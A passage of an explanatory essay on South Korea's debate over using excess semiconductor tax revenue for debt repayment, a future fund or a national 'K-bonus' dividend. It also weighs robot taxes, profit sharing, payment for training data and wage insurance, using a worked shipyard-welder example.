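Several economists want the windfall to repay debt first. In *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충*, Hwang Seong-hyeon of Incheon National University told 박 (2026) that the basic problem is building up a large reserve while the national debt is still growing. Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University objected to putting taxpayers' money into risky assets and wanted to use the windfall for debt and future pensions.

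The reserve is small compared with the roughly 1,510 trillion won the state will owe in 2027, but their point is stronger than that suggests. Using the whole reserve to repay debt at 3% interest would save about 3.9 trillion won a year, while investing it at a 4% return would earn 5.2 trillion. The extra 1.3 trillion won or so in a normal year is little reward for the risk that share prices fall. The better reason for a reserve is that it would give the government cash in a slump, when tax revenue from chips falls and unemployment rises.

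The Assembly tightened its control. The government may now change the main spending items by up to 20% without a vote, down from 30%. It may also use the reserve to repay bonds. Some experts told 박 that this was a reasonable compromise. The fund will open in 2027, and the ministry still has to transfer the excess revenue into it.

### The "K-bonus"

Kim Min-seok revived the idea of a cash dividend on 30 November, just before the vote. The former prime minister, by then leader of the ruling Democratic Party, wrote on X that it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a national dividend or "K-bonus" while real incomes were falling and domestic demand was weak. Edaily immediately compared the idea with Kim Yong-beom's proposal.

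Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the opposition People Power Party, replied that people need jobs, not dividends, and accused the government of wanting to scatter money because its approval ratings had collapsed. Kim Min-seok said the next day that he hadn't settled on any one method. He defended the principle much as Kim Yong-beom had, saying that the excess revenue reflected the state's role and the people's contribution, according to Insight's *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박* (2026).

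His proposal came too late for the 2027 budget. In theory, the government could draw on the new fund's reserve in a supplementary budget early next year, as 이 (2026) explained in *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나*. Sharing out the 39.2 trillion won of excess revenue would give each person a single payment of about 770,000 won, rather than a basic income. If people spent it as they spent the 2020 relief payment, it would add between 10 and 14 trillion won to consumption, which might help shops through a weak year.

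Jang's alternative has a similar weakness. If AI reduces the number of jobs, as Lee fears, telling people they need jobs won't create more. Chip factories employ few people for the money they earn, so even a long boom may produce large profits but few jobs.

### Robots and the workers who train them

A national dividend would give an unemployed welder the same sum as a Samsung engineer. Hassabis reportedly suggested that part of the gain from robots should go to supporting workers, which would direct the money more narrowly. Different ways of doing this would help different workers.

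Under a robot tax, a company pays the state for using machines that replace people. The state can spend the revenue on anyone, including people who have lost their jobs. The tax also makes robots more expensive, so companies replace fewer workers. But it is hard to define, because a program that does the work of ten bookkeepers isn't plainly a robot in the way that an industrial arm that welds car doors is. A tax on the arm alone would penalise factories and let offices automate untaxed.

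Under profit sharing, a company pays part of its profits to its own staff. SK hynix agreed with its union in 2025 to put 10% of operating profit into bonuses, with no upper limit. This gives workers a direct share of the AI boom, but only if their employer profits from it. Cleaners employed by a contractor usually get nothing, and neither does anyone the company has dismissed. Kim Yong-beom said in June that very large bonuses needed some institutional standard.

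Payment for training data would go to the people whose work the machines learn from, which fits the narrower version of Hassabis's remark. This is already a practical question in Korea, where the industry ministry plans to turn skilled workers' tacit knowledge into manufacturing data and to test humanoid robots, according to KDI. Tacit knowledge is what a worker can do but can't easily write down, such as telling from the sound of the arc that a weld is going wrong.

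Economists have given robot taxes the most attention, though they generally dislike taxes on machinery because such taxes make production less efficient. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles examined an exception in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). They modeled an American economy in which robots can do routine jobs and people can't switch from the type of work they chose when young. As robots become cheaper, the wages of routine workers fall behind. A robot tax slows this, so the government needs to redistribute less through income tax, which discourages work.

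"Should Robots Be Taxed?" finds that the government should tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the labour force, and stop once they have retired. By then, younger people will have chosen other work, so the tax would do harm without protecting anyone. This is a much stronger argument for helping a 55-year-old welder than for a permanent tax. The finding also depends on how well young people can find work that machines can't do. If AI keeps taking over new kinds of work, other workers will still need protection after today's routine workers retire.

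In 2017, Korea reduced a tax break for companies that bought equipment to raise productivity. The change is sometimes called the world's first robot tax, but a company that bought robots still paid less tax than if it had bought none. Companies could deduct between 3% and 7% of what they spent, depending on their size, and the government cut the rate by up to two percentage points, so a company that bought robots for 1 billion won lost at most 20 million won of tax relief. The idea of linking robot taxes to basic income goes back at least to June 2018 in Korea, when Yun Suk-myung, a welfare researcher, spoke to members of the National Assembly about basic income and a "machine tax" in *기본소득 및 기계세 도입 관련 논의* (2018).

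The dispute at Hyundai Motor in January 2026 shows how workers could also press a claim by bargaining over the introduction of robots. Hyundai had announced that it would use Atlas robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028. The union declared that no robot would enter a plant without its agreement. It could give that agreement in return for job guarantees, retraining or a share of the savings, although its declaration sounded like a refusal to accept any automation.

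The union's position is strongest before the robots have learned the work. A company has to keep good welders willing to demonstrate their skill only until it has recorded them, so workers who want payment for their data should negotiate before recording starts. But the union represents current employees, not people whom Hyundai would have hired in ten years, and it can't stop the company from using Atlas in Georgia.

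### One welder and a hundred others

Suppose a shipyard records one of its best welders for 200 hours. A robotics company uses the recordings to train robots, and another shipyard buys enough of them to replace 100 welders. Each welder earned 50 million won a year and cost the yard 60 million, so the yard saves 6 billion won a year in labour. The robots cost 2.5 billion won a year, which leaves a gain of 3.5 billion.

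The robot depends on the recordings the welder made. At an hourly wage of 30,000 won, the welder would earn 6 million won for the 200 hours. A royalty of 1% of the gain would be 35 million won a year, and more if other yards bought the robot too. Inventors already have a similar claim, since Korean law requires employers who take over an employee's invention to pay fair compensation. But a skilled movement isn't normally an invention, so the welder would need a contract or a new law.

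How much this welder should get depends partly on how many others could have done the same. If fifty welders were equally good, the robotics company could choose one who asked for less, and the market price would be little more than the wage. If the company used recordings of 1,000 welders, a 1% royalty would give each only 35,000 won a year. This makes it hard to share the gains from AI by paying people for data, because AI companies usually use data from a great many people at once. A fair minimum would be the welder's consent, proper pay for the extra work and, when one person's skill clearly matters, a modest royalty.

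The 100 welders who lost their jobs contributed nothing to this robot. Their claim rests on their loss, which is far larger than the trainer's contribution. Their situation differs from that of a baker who closes because of a competitor next door and is owed nothing. One baker can find other work in town, but the 100 welders are all looking for jobs at the same time, with a skill that has just lost much of its value. The gain is also large enough to help them and still leave the yard better off.

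Wage insurance would be one way to do it. If a former welder finds a job that pays 35 million won, the state could make up half the 15 million won difference for three years. Doing this for all 100 welders would cost 750 million won a year. A 30% tax on the yearly cost of the robots would cover it, and the yard would still gain 2.75 billion won. A welder who finds no job would need more money, as well as training. If the yard were in Vietnam, its workers' loss would be just as real, but the Korean state could not tax the robots and would have no duty under Korean law to help the workers.

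Everyone else has a weaker claim in this case. The public helped pay for vocational schools, ports and research, and is entitled to ordinary taxes on the profit. A 25% tax on 3.5 billion won would raise 875 million won, or about 17 won per citizen. If machines replaced a million workers on similar terms, the tax would raise 8.75 trillion won a year, enough to give everyone about 170,000 won.

| Way of sharing the gain | The trainer | Each displaced welder | Every other citizen |
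|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty of 1% | 35 million won a year | Nothing | Nothing |
| Profit sharing at the yard that uses the robots | Nothing | Nothing after dismissal | Nothing, except for remaining staff |
| Robot tax spent on wage insurance | Nothing | 7.5 million won a year for three years | Nothing |
| Profit tax shared equally | 17 won a year | 17 won a year | 17 won a year |

On these figures, a national dividend would be a very poor substitute for helping displaced workers. Even if machines replaced a million workers, each displaced worker would receive 170,000 won, less than two days' pay. While most people still have work, the money would have to go to displaced workers first.

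If AI does most kinds of work, a payment to everyone would become easier to defend than a royalty or wage insurance. Officials could no longer identify displaced workers, because many people would never have had a job to lose, and it would be pointless to ask which of millions of recordings were used to train the machines. The dividend would also be much larger, since far more of the country's income would go to the owners of machines, but Korea would still need to be able to tax those owners.
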